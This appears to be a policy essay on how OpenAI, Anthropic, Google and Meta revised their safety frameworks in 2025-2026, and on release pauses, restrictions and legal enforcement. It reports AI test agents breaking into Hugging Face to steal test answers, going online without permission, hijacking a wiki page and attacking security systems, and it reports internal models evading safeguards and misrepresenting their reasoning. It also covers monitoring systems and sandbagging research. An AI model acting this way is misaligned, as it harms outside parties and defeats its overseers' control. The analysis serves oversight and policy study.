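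At the highest risk level, "Critical", the new rule is stricter on paper. The old version allowed further development if mitigations brought the risk down to "high". The new one requires OpenAI to halt development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. The company faced this rule in August 2026, when, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level.

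### The removal of persuasion

OpenAI's 2023 framework had four levels for persuasion. A model at "medium" could write as persuasively as a typical newspaper opinion piece. At "high", it would match someone who could change opinion across a country, and at "critical" it could get almost anyone to act against their natural interest. Under the framework, OpenAI could not release a model that stayed at "high" after mitigation.

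In 2025 OpenAI adopted five criteria for the risks it tracks. Each risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI says persuasion does not meet these criteria, but not which ones it fails. The most likely one is severity, because OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model that swung a national election might cause neither, so the definition would exclude persuasion before anyone had tested a model.

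OpenAI also argues that many of the problems need a response from all of society. The blogger thezvi replies in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that this doesn't excuse the company from doing its part. That is right, since the same could be said of cyberattacks, which OpenAI still tracks while promising to work on better public policy. The company could have kept persuasion among its "research categories", the list it created for risks it can't yet measure well. It moved nuclear and radiological weapons there in the same revision.

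A related category, "harmful manipulation", has since returned in response to new laws. It is among the risk tiers in a separate Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI (2026) published in May 2026 to show how its practices fit new Californian and European rules. The Preparedness Framework remains the basis for the company's own approach.

### Google and Meta

Google DeepMind has both loosened and tightened its framework. In February 2025 it added a warning that its adoption of some measures might depend on whether other developers adopted them too. In September 2025 it added the threshold for harmful manipulation and extended its safety reviews to large-scale internal use of models that reach certain thresholds. OpenAI had removed persuasion from its own framework five months earlier, so the evidence available that year did not require either decision.

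Meta's first framework, from February 2025, covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Version 2 added loss of control and a provision for dangers that nobody has identified yet.

The companies also borrow from one another. OpenAI credits Meta's framework as an influence on its five criteria and says its own reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's. Companies can copy good safeguards this way, but they can also copy exemptions. GovAI raises this second concern about Anthropic's rewrite.

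### What became stricter

Anthropic must now publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering every publicly deployed model and the internal models that pose significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports. It must explain why it thinks the benefits justify the risks, and acknowledge a significant risk even when rivals' models are just as dangerous. If it finds that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds than any it has publicly analysed, it must publish an analysis within 30 days.

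The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer still make the final decision in most cases. But if Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by pointing to the risks that other developers already impose, both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. This gives the trust a veto when competition is most likely to distort the company's judgement. About once a year, Anthropic must also commission an outside check of whether it followed its own procedures.

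Outside reviewers have also gained some independence. Anthropic could have vetoed the October review by Jurkovic and colleagues, but for the November reviews METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had removed anything and whether its findings depended on the missing material. The policy goes further and says reviewers will be free to publish anything that isn't confidential, including criticism of how Anthropic treated them. But the exception for confidential material is wide, as Anthropic's heavy redactions in METR's November assessment show.

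Anthropic has also replaced some old requirements with a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals that it describes as "not hard commitments". Such goals can still lead to safety work. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October 2026 the company finished an automated system for attacking its own biological-weapons filters. The system was meant to find weaknesses at least as well as all the participants in the company's bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws. Anthropic met the goal almost three months early, though it judged the result itself.

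OpenAI's 2025 revision made AI self-improvement a separate tracked risk and gave more attention to misbehaviour by models that only staff use. OpenAI also began research on "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the new version "clearly better" overall but inadequate.

Most of these additions require a company to study a risk, write about it or let others read about it. The largest duties the companies relaxed were to hold back a model. Reporting can lead to restraint, since 200 employees who have read an alarming report are hard to ignore, but the decision stays with people who also have to think about revenue.

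### Does a careless rival justify weaker safeguards?

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME magazine that no one would benefit if the company stopped training models while its competitors continued. Anthropic also argues in the policy that careless developers would then set the pace, and careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research and influence events.

The strength of this argument depends on the kind of harm. Suppose criminals who want help with an attack can try two companies' models. The careless company's model helps half of them, and the careful company's helps one in 100. If the outcomes of the two attempts are independent, 50.5 per cent of criminals get help from at least one model. If the careful company then relaxes its safeguards until its model helps 40 per cent, it is still safer than its rival, but the share of criminals who get help rises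 to 70 per cent. The change would be harmless only if the rival's model already helped nearly everyone who asked.

OpenAI's clause on rivals allows for this. It lets OpenAI relax its safeguards only after rigorously confirming what the rival has done, and only if the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. OpenAI must also announce the change, keep its safeguards better than the rival's and share information to prove it. The condition on overall risk is the most important, because a rule that only required OpenAI to be safer than the worst developer would have allowed the relaxation in the example. But OpenAI would estimate the overall risk itself, while losing customers to the rival.

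The argument is much weaker for accidents, because one company's recklessness doesn't make another's any less dangerous. If one company's model has a 5 per cent chance of escaping human control, a second company that takes the same risk independently raises the chance of at least one escape to 9.75 per cent. Rivalry also doesn't justify weaker protection against theft, since a stolen model may go straight to the competitor or hostile state the company was trying to stay ahead of. It does give a company a reason to keep spending on research when better security would mean months of delay, but that reason is about money and time, and the company should say so.

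The argument best supports continuing to develop models, with strong safeguards, when a pause would achieve nothing. Even then, it depends on rivals not responding to the pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), describes rivals responding to his company's example. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and says that those companies then become much more interested in it. If one company's example has that much influence, pausing alone might do some good.

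Amodei still considers a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, but he now wants to slow it down. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models in November 2026. This does not refute Kaplan, because pausing releases is a smaller step than pausing training, but it shows that a company can restrain itself without waiting for all its rivals to agree.

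### Was the original pledge workable?

Anthropic admitted to four lapses in the first year of its safety policy, which it describes as posing minimal risk. It finished one round of tests three days late. It changed a test without updating the policy. Some tests left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, such as giving it several attempts. In one area, the tests could not show, as promised, that a model was a safe distance below the threshold, because nobody knew how to measure that distance reliably.

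Thresholds have been hard to define. Anthropic's threshold for automated research would be met if models could replace its entire research staff at a competitive cost, or if AI doubled the pace of progress, fitting two years' normal progress into one. If models' effective computing power (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) normally grows ninefold in a year, doubling the pace would mean 81-fold growth (9 × 9) in a year.

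In July 2026 Anthropic also settled whether the threshold is met when AI only makes up for a slowdown. If progress would have fallen to threefold a year without AI's help, and AI keeps it at ninefold, then AI has doubled the pace, because the same gain would otherwise have taken two years. The threshold is still not met, because progress is no faster than before. Anthropic reasons that such a trend might just continue, whereas the threshold is meant to detect the start of a runaway acceleration. The distinction is sensible, and it would have been very hard to foresee in 2023.

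None of this required Anthropic to drop the pledge to hold back. Its stated reason was instead the behaviour of rivals, though it acknowledged that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". The pledge was never absolute, because earlier versions of the framework warned that the company might revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. Anthropic could have waited for that to happen and then explained which rival had made the change necessary. It could also have kept a smaller pledge, such as an automatic 60-day pause whenever a model crossed a threshold without the right safeguards, with the board deciding what to do next. A pause of that length would be expensive, but a leading developer could still compete afterwards.

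GovAI prefers a company that is honest about its limits to one that makes promises it won't keep. This preference is reasonable because governments and employees may rely on a pledge, and they are better off learning that it is worthless before a crisis than during one. As Karnofsky found, a strict pledge can also put pressure on staff to conclude that a model is harmless. But weakening a pledge also removes the restraint it imposed, and being honest about the change does not replace that restraint.

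### Rising danger without a tripwire

Chris Painter of METR warned that without fixed thresholds, danger could rise gradually, with no single moment that sets off an alarm. The events of 2026 partly support his warning.

Anthropic reported in August that its progress had accelerated by less than a factor of two. The company was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the 2025 speedup, but believed its models had been a key factor in sustaining the faster pace. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, relays METR's calculation that the figures in the report's private version implied a factor of 1.97. In the ninefold example, that would mean growth of about 76 times a year instead of 81. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. Cotra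 (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, took METR's later findings to mean that Anthropic had crossed it by November.

On 10 November Anthropic declared in an amendment to its stock-market prospectus that the threshold had been met. Zinner found no separate announcement. The company based the decision on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress. In an earlier amendment, it had conceded that it had "in the past not identified" a significant acceleration until after it happened.

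So outsiders did notice the danger rising, largely because of the reports and reviews that version 3 introduced. Painter's warning applies better to what happened next. Anthropic had promised in version 2.2 not to train or deploy a model beyond such a threshold without the required safeguards. Version 3.4 does not automatically require the company to stop when a model meets the threshold, and Anthropic said it was "evaluating the implications".

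Even the duty to get an outside review is unclear. Anthropic must get one when a heavily redacted Risk Report covers a model that crosses the threshold. But Anthropic met the threshold on the basis of expected future models, and says its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably hasn't crossed it. Read literally, the policy could let Anthropic pass the threshold without yet having to get a review. Anthropic should get one anyway.

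Max Tegmark, who leads the Future of Life Institute, blames incentives that all the laboratories share. His explanation fits the record fairly well. Within about a year of one another, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all made some safeguards depend on what their rivals do. But shared incentives do not explain why Google added manipulation to its framework when OpenAI dropped persuasion from its own, or why Anthropic gave its trust new powers, so companies under the same pressure still have choices. If Tegmark is mostly right, a rule that binds all the companies, which Anthropic says it also wants, will do more good than criticising one company's rewrite.

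### Telling learning from retreat

A company that never revised its framework would be following rules written for much weaker models. Outsiders can judge whether a revision reflects learning or retreat by asking whether the company's models were close to a threshold, whether it cited new evidence, what it gave up by making the change, and whether it consulted anyone outside the company.

| Change | Was a threshold near? | New evidence | Effect on the company |
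|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic doubles the interval between tests (2024) | Not clearly, but it had just missed the old deadline | A year's experience of rushed testing | Less frequent work |
| OpenAI drops persuasion (2025) | One level away; it had rated GPT-4o "medium" | None about persuasion | Removes a possible bar to release |
| OpenAI adds its clause on rivals (2025) | Yes; it expected models capable of severe harm soon | None; an argument about overall risk | Lets it relax safeguards later, on conditions |
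| Anthropic excludes more insiders (2025) | Yes, eight days before it first applied the standard | An argument about who would steal a model | Less security work |
| Anthropic drops its pledge to act alone (2026) | Yes, two weeks after it called one threshold increasingly hard to rule out | An argument about rivals | Frees it to continue, but adds Risk Reports |
| Anthropic lets its trust demand outside reviews (2026) | Yes | None needed | Gives up some control |
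| Anthropic rewords the research threshold (2026) | Yes, by METR's figure of 1.97 | Problems that came up in discussion | Makes the threshold harder to meet in some cases |

Anthropic seems to have learned from experience when it lengthened the interval between tests. It had tried the old rule, found that it produced worse tests and admitted missing the deadline. OpenAI's removal of persuasion from its framework looks most like a retreat, because the company had no new evidence that the risk was smaller and gave up a limit that might one day have stopped a release.

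The exclusion of insiders is harder to judge. Anthropic may well be right that the main biological danger came from many users getting round a model's safeguards, and that few employees were in a position to steal the model. But it made this argument in the week before it launched Claude Opus 4 under the standard, when meeting the old wording would have been most expensive. If it had published the same reasoning six months earlier, few people would have had reason to be suspicious.

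Timing can also make a change look more suspicious than it is, because people often find a threshold's flaws only when they try to apply it. The July rewording came just a week before the date that the August Risk Report covers. But four months later, Anthropic declared the reworded threshold met without waiting for proof from its current models. A company trying to avoid the threshold would be unlikely to do that, although the declaration was also easier to make once it no longer required the company to stop.

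When Anthropic dropped its pledge in February, it retreated on the central duty but made real improvements to its reporting. Two weeks earlier, it had written that ruling out that a model had crossed its threshold for automating junior researchers' work required judgements "more subjective than we would like". To its credit, it was already publishing reports on the risk of sabotage as though the model might have crossed that threshold. But the difficulty of ruling this out was a reason to improve the measurements, and it has no bearing on whether rivals would stop.

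Consultation is the hardest of the four to check. OpenAI mentions "external consultations" in its 2025 framework without naming anyone. According to TIME, Painter read an early draft of Anthropic's version 3 and still had serious concerns. Asking a critic for comments is better than not asking, but readers can learn more if the company publishes the comments and explains which ones it rejected.

When a company loosens a rule, it could make these disputes much easier to settle by testing its next release against both the old and new versions and publishing the results. If the model passes under both, the change made no difference to that release. If it passes only under the new rule, the company would have to explain why the old rule was wrong. Anthropic could have done this in August by stating whether its July models met the threshold as worded in April, before the change.

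## What has made companies delay or restrict a release

Companies have loosened many of their written commitments to hold back a model, but in 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic delayed or restricted important releases, sometimes at considerable cost. Their reasons matter when deciding how far to trust them. A company will probably hold back a model again if its own rules required it the first time, but if it was reacting to an accident in the news, it may not do so until there is another.

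### OpenAI's two-week pause

The pause followed the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by AI agents that OpenAI was testing. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that about 700 agents took part, in effect trying to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. KQED, a Californian public broadcaster, reports that Hugging Face detected and shut down the intrusion days before OpenAI linked it to its own testing.

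OpenAI had missed earlier warning signs. In late May one of its teams saw agents going online without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the staff on call let the test continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) takes these events from OpenAI's technical report, which also found that training had sometimes rewarded models for exploiting flaws in their environments.

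A second problem arose on 6 August, when OpenAI concluded that Astra might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI assigns that level to a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or that can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a goal. Astra had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face.

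OpenAI described its response on 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), and gave an update on 1 September:

| Activity | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Frontier models running code or using online tools in research clusters | Stopped it right after the incident, then let each kind of work resume once it was secure |
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Stopped it for two weeks |
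| The largest planned reinforcement learning run | Held it back until 28 August |
| Work with Astra that did not meet new security rules | Paused it from 7 August until staff had moved it to safer environments |
| Smaller training runs, other research and customer products | Mostly continued |

The company also changed how it monitors its models. Detectors now check a model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) and pass anything suspicious to more thorough automated investigators. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, staff are supposed to stop the work unless they can show within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Under that rule, the people on call on 27 June would have needed a reason to let the test continue, whereas at the time they needed a reason to stop it.

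OpenAI also isolated risky work from the internet and from its other networks, and applied its alignment training at more stages. On 1 September it confirmed that GPT-6 Astra was Critical but judged the safeguards good enough for release. It released the model to a limited set of organisations on 3 September, and paying subscribers were due to get access within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Only a small group of testers got access to the model's most advanced cybersecurity abilities.

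The evidence for the safeguards was encouraging but incomplete. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in tests that used tricks to get forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. At Astra's rate, someone who made ten independent attempts would have a 59 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, so OpenAI also relies on filters and on checks of risky accounts. In another test, based on the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding security systems in 56 per cent of trials and Astra in none. Six days after the launch, OpenAI added a warning to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the lack of observed failures did not show that the model was reliable in other settings.

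### What caused the pause

The incident most likely caused the two-week stop. OpenAI wrote on 1 September that it had paused the training after the incident to harden its training infrastructure. The new monitoring also covers training and tests with tools for every model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had rated that model only "High", so the rule for Critical models cannot explain the monitoring.

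That rule explains some of what followed. From 7 August OpenAI monitored all of Astra's work with tools and suspended any that did not meet the stricter security standard, as one would expect from its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI also published a finding that was bound to delay its own product, even though outsiders could not have known Astra's test results otherwise. This is good evidence that a written threshold can affect a launch, although the company was already under scrutiny when it published the finding.

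OpenAI's explanations differ. The company told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically" (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). That is hard to reconcile with its later account of the pause, though it may be true of safeguards OpenAI was already planning. Sam Altman, the chief executive, gave TIME a broader reason: OpenAI's most capable models had shown "various degrees of misalignment" and were improving faster than expected.

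Outside pressure was growing too. Two members of Congress introduced a bill on 23 July that cited the break-in, and CyberScoop reports that 15 state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI in August demanding more details. More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google signed a letter asking industry and government to slow frontier development together. Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena on 24 August, too late to have caused the pause. OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public, which would normally be a reason to hurry, but a second break-in just before the sale could have cost far more than a delay.

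OpenAI would probably have repaired its test environment once it understood what had happened, but it is doubtful that it would have halted training for two weeks if Hugging Face had not found the intruders first. In May and June, when nobody outside the company knew that its agents were getting online, OpenAI let the work continue. Those early signs were much less alarming than a break-in and are easier to interpret in hindsight, but OpenAI admits that some of them could have led to an earlier response. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) adds that the company had failed to disclose another incident, in which its agents took over a page on a German wiki.

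OpenAI says the security work brought "great cost and delays" but gives no total. Experts told Fortune that the computing power for investigating the attack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, a small sum for a company with annual revenue of roughly $20 billion. The monitoring costs more in the long run because it adds about 20 per cent to the computing power needed for the work it covers. The delay may have cost even more, because OpenAI could not count on its closest rival to wait. Anthropic had just said that its own most capable models needed no pause if it followed its planned safeguards.

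eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) relays a warning from Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, that slowing down voluntarily "worsens your positioning in the race". He also thinks outsiders can rarely tell whether a company is sincere about a pause. In this case OpenAI released Astra 27 days after announcing that it might be Critical, which suggests that a developer can afford a delay of a few weeks. It is poor evidence that one could afford six months.

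### A restriction that no rule required

Four months earlier, Anthropic had restricted a model, Claude Mythos Preview, without an accident to prompt it. The model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not make the model generally available, but it gave access to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, so that they could repair flaws before attackers found them. Willison (2026), an independent developer, supported the decision in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

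Anthropic also spent 24 hours checking that an early version of the model would not damage internal systems before letting staff use it widely on 24 February. This was the first time it had done such a review.

According to a footnote in the model's system card, the decision to restrict release did not stem from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, under which the company still rated the catastrophic risks as low. Its executives therefore held the model back on their own judgement, which is evidence that companies sometimes do more than their rules require. But executives facing a similar choice in future could release the model without breaking any promise. The case also exposes a gap in the policy, which would not have required a restriction for the danger that led Anthropic to withhold the model.

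Restricting the release cost Anthropic money, though the net cost may have been small. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company promised partners up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. It also gave up sales to everyone else for nine weeks, until it launched Fable 5, a version of a later Mythos model with stronger safeguards. In return it got worldwide publicity and closer ties with some of the largest technology companies, which would pay for the model once their free use ran out.

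Anthropic was not responding to public alarm, because nobody outside the company would have known how capable the model was if Anthropic had kept quiet. But a wave of attacks that investigators traced to Claude would have been very public, so a company that cared only about its reputation might have made the same choice.

Some unreleased models were never meant for sale, so they shouldn't count as evidence of a company's caution. In August Anthropic disclosed a stronger "Model 2" that its staff used heavily and that it had no plans to release. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that it routinely trains exploratory models it never intends to sell.

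### The order that suspended Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later the US government barred foreign nationals, including those in the United States, from using it or Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality right away, so it suspended both models for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls this the first known use of US export controls on a specific frontier model.

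The government acted after Amazon researchers found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), less capable models could find the same flaws, and all eight other models the company tested could write the same exploit code. If so, the order did little to protect anyone, because an attacker could have used an older model. Anthropic had an interest in reaching that conclusion, but it also reports that government researchers tested the safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong.

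Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99 per cent of the time. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, after a 19-day suspension. The filter also blocks more harmless coding requests than before, a drawback that outlasted the suspension. Anthropic promised to give officials earlier access to important new models and to assign staff to work with their testers.

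Anthropic would not have suspended Fable 5 unprompted. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, relays a Politico report that Dario Amodei resisted requests to withdraw the model voluntarily. He had a lot to lose, since investors had valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May and the company was preparing to go public. Continued hostility from the government could have endangered the share sale, so Anthropic also had a reason to cooperate afterwards.

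The order shows that a government can stop a release within days. It worked less well as regulation because there was no agreed standard for how serious a breach of a model's safeguards must be before officials step in. Anthropic said it had not received detailed written support for the government's position. Anthropic has since proposed scoring each breach by how much it adds to an attacker's abilities, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack and how easily they could find it. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that OpenAI was also asked to limit its new model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners.

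### Staff who want their companies to stop

By the autumn some of the strongest pressure for restraint came from employees. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report of 24 November, draws on accounts from more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believe the strongest internal models can be released safely. These models are far more powerful than the public ones and have been difficult, perhaps impossible, to control in internal tests. Some get round safeguards to score better, and some hide or misrepresent their reasoning.

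Some employees think researchers can solve the problem, some want to keep future frontier models inside the companies, and others want to stop training new ones. Several said they feared that executives would put profits first. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, had announced in September that he was leaving. In posts quoted by Fortune (2026), he accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence".

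Two dozen anonymous sources are enough to establish that the debate is serious, but not how many of the companies' thousands of employees share these doubts, especially since worried employees are more likely to talk to a reporter. Anthropic could find out fairly easily. Its policy already requires it to show unredacted Risk Reports to at least 200 employees, and it could ask them in a secret ballot whether they would release the model, then publish the count.

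An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even at a cost. Anthropic is right that internal models can be unsafe, since the attack on Hugging Face came from models under test. That is also a reason to worry about Anthropic's own heavy internal use of unreleased models.

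OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests, and Anthropic paused general releases of new advanced models in November. Anthropic's spokesperson also said the company had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security. If Anthropic made that decision without publicity, it comes closest of the three to restraint that was not meant for public view. But the spokesperson apparently named neither the model nor the length of the delay, so outsiders cannot tell how much it cost the company.

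Some leaders of AI companies now want outside restraints on their work. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common until the industry shares a safety standard. He also wants government agencies and outside auditors to enforce the companies' safety frameworks.

### What the law can enforce

Several laws already give some promises legal force, though they cover different companies and different failures:

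| Source of the duty | Whom it binds | What triggers it | Penalty | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Large frontier developers | Breaking their own framework, making false safety statements or failing to report a critical incident | Up to $1 million per violation | A state official said the Hugging Face incident fell below the reporting threshold |
| SB 53's whistleblower rules | All frontier developers | Silencing or punishing safety staff who report serious danger | The employee can sue and recover legal fees | No publicly known case |
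| EU AI Act, with its code of practice | Companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU | Failing to assess and reduce serious risks, among other duties | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Fines possible only since August 2026 |
| Federal consumer protection law | Most companies | Unfair or deceptive conduct | Usually an order, then fines for breaking it | Investigation of Anthropic and OpenAI |
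| State consumer protection laws | Companies that sell to people in the state | Similar conduct, with differences between states | Fines and court orders | Nine states have sued OpenAI |
| Anthropic's ownership structure | Its directors | The judgement of the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Losing a board seat | Untested in any public dispute over a release |

SB 53 comes closest to making a safety framework binding. It applies in full to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and only California's attorney general can seek penalties, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025). Large developers must also send the state regular assessments of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. But a company with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes, so bad publicity or a court's demand for documents would probably worry it more than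 a $1 million fine.

The attack on Hugging Face exposed a larger weakness in the reporting rules. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), such incidents include a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee describes catastrophic risks as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The break-in injured nobody, so OpenAI did not have to report it, and the public learned the details from OpenAI and outside investigators.

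European reporting rules may have the same gap. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* warns that they may not cover the internal research model that carried out most of the breach. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in Congress in July, would let the government order a developer to shut down its most powerful models. But it would require developers to report only events outside structured testing, so it too could miss an accident like OpenAI's, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. A better rule would require a report whenever a model gets into someone else's systems without permission, whatever the developer was doing at the time.

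Under SB 53, frontier developers also may not stop certain employees from disclosing a serious danger or a breach of the law. Employees can sue if a company violates these rights, according to Latham & Watkins. The protection covers only employees whose work is to assess or manage critical safety risks, and only when they report to the authorities or to suitable people inside the company. An engineer who described her fears to Axios could not rely on it, which may be one reason Mills's sources are anonymous.

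Developers that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act, which is binding. Those that refuse must show this in another way. The possible fines are much larger than California's. A company with a turnover of $20 billion could be fined 3 per cent of that, or $600 million, which is enough to affect whether it spends another month on testing. The European Commission gained the power to impose these fines only on 2 August 2026, so companies have little experience of how it will use that power.

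Consumer protection law is the only one of these that would clearly apply to the maker of the companion chatbot, which has not trained a frontier model. If the company advertised its crisis filter as reliable after the filter had failed its tests, regulators could treat the advertisement as deceptive. A frontier developer that breaks a voluntary promise can face a similar legal problem, because customers may have relied on the promise. This risk also gives companies a reason to promise less, though the law forbids unfair practices as well as false claims.

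Regulators have begun to use these powers. The Federal Trade Commission confirmed its investigation in October and later that month demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, 2026). Florida sued OpenAI in June, and eight state attorneys general followed on 14 October, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, 2026). The eight allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections". It is not yet clear whether a court will punish a broken safety promise, but the cases may reveal internal documents showing who knew about a risk before a launch.

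Ownership changes who can punish executives for a delay. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Fortune, 2026) describes the arrangement in Anthropic's October filing to go public. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the board, and its trustees may not directly hold company stock. The seven founders hold, through a separate company, a single share that carries 50.1 per cent of the vote on almost everything except the choice of those directors. Each founder has pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity, which they can do without losing that control.

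Anthropic has since gone public, and its shareholders cannot vote out the board for holding back a profitable model. They can still sell their shares, which would make raising money more expensive and reduce the value of employees' stock. The structure also does not require anyone to be careful. If the founders wanted to release a model too early, outside shareholders could not outvote them, and the trust could usually respond only by replacing directors, perhaps after the launch. The company can also amend the rules that give the trust this power.
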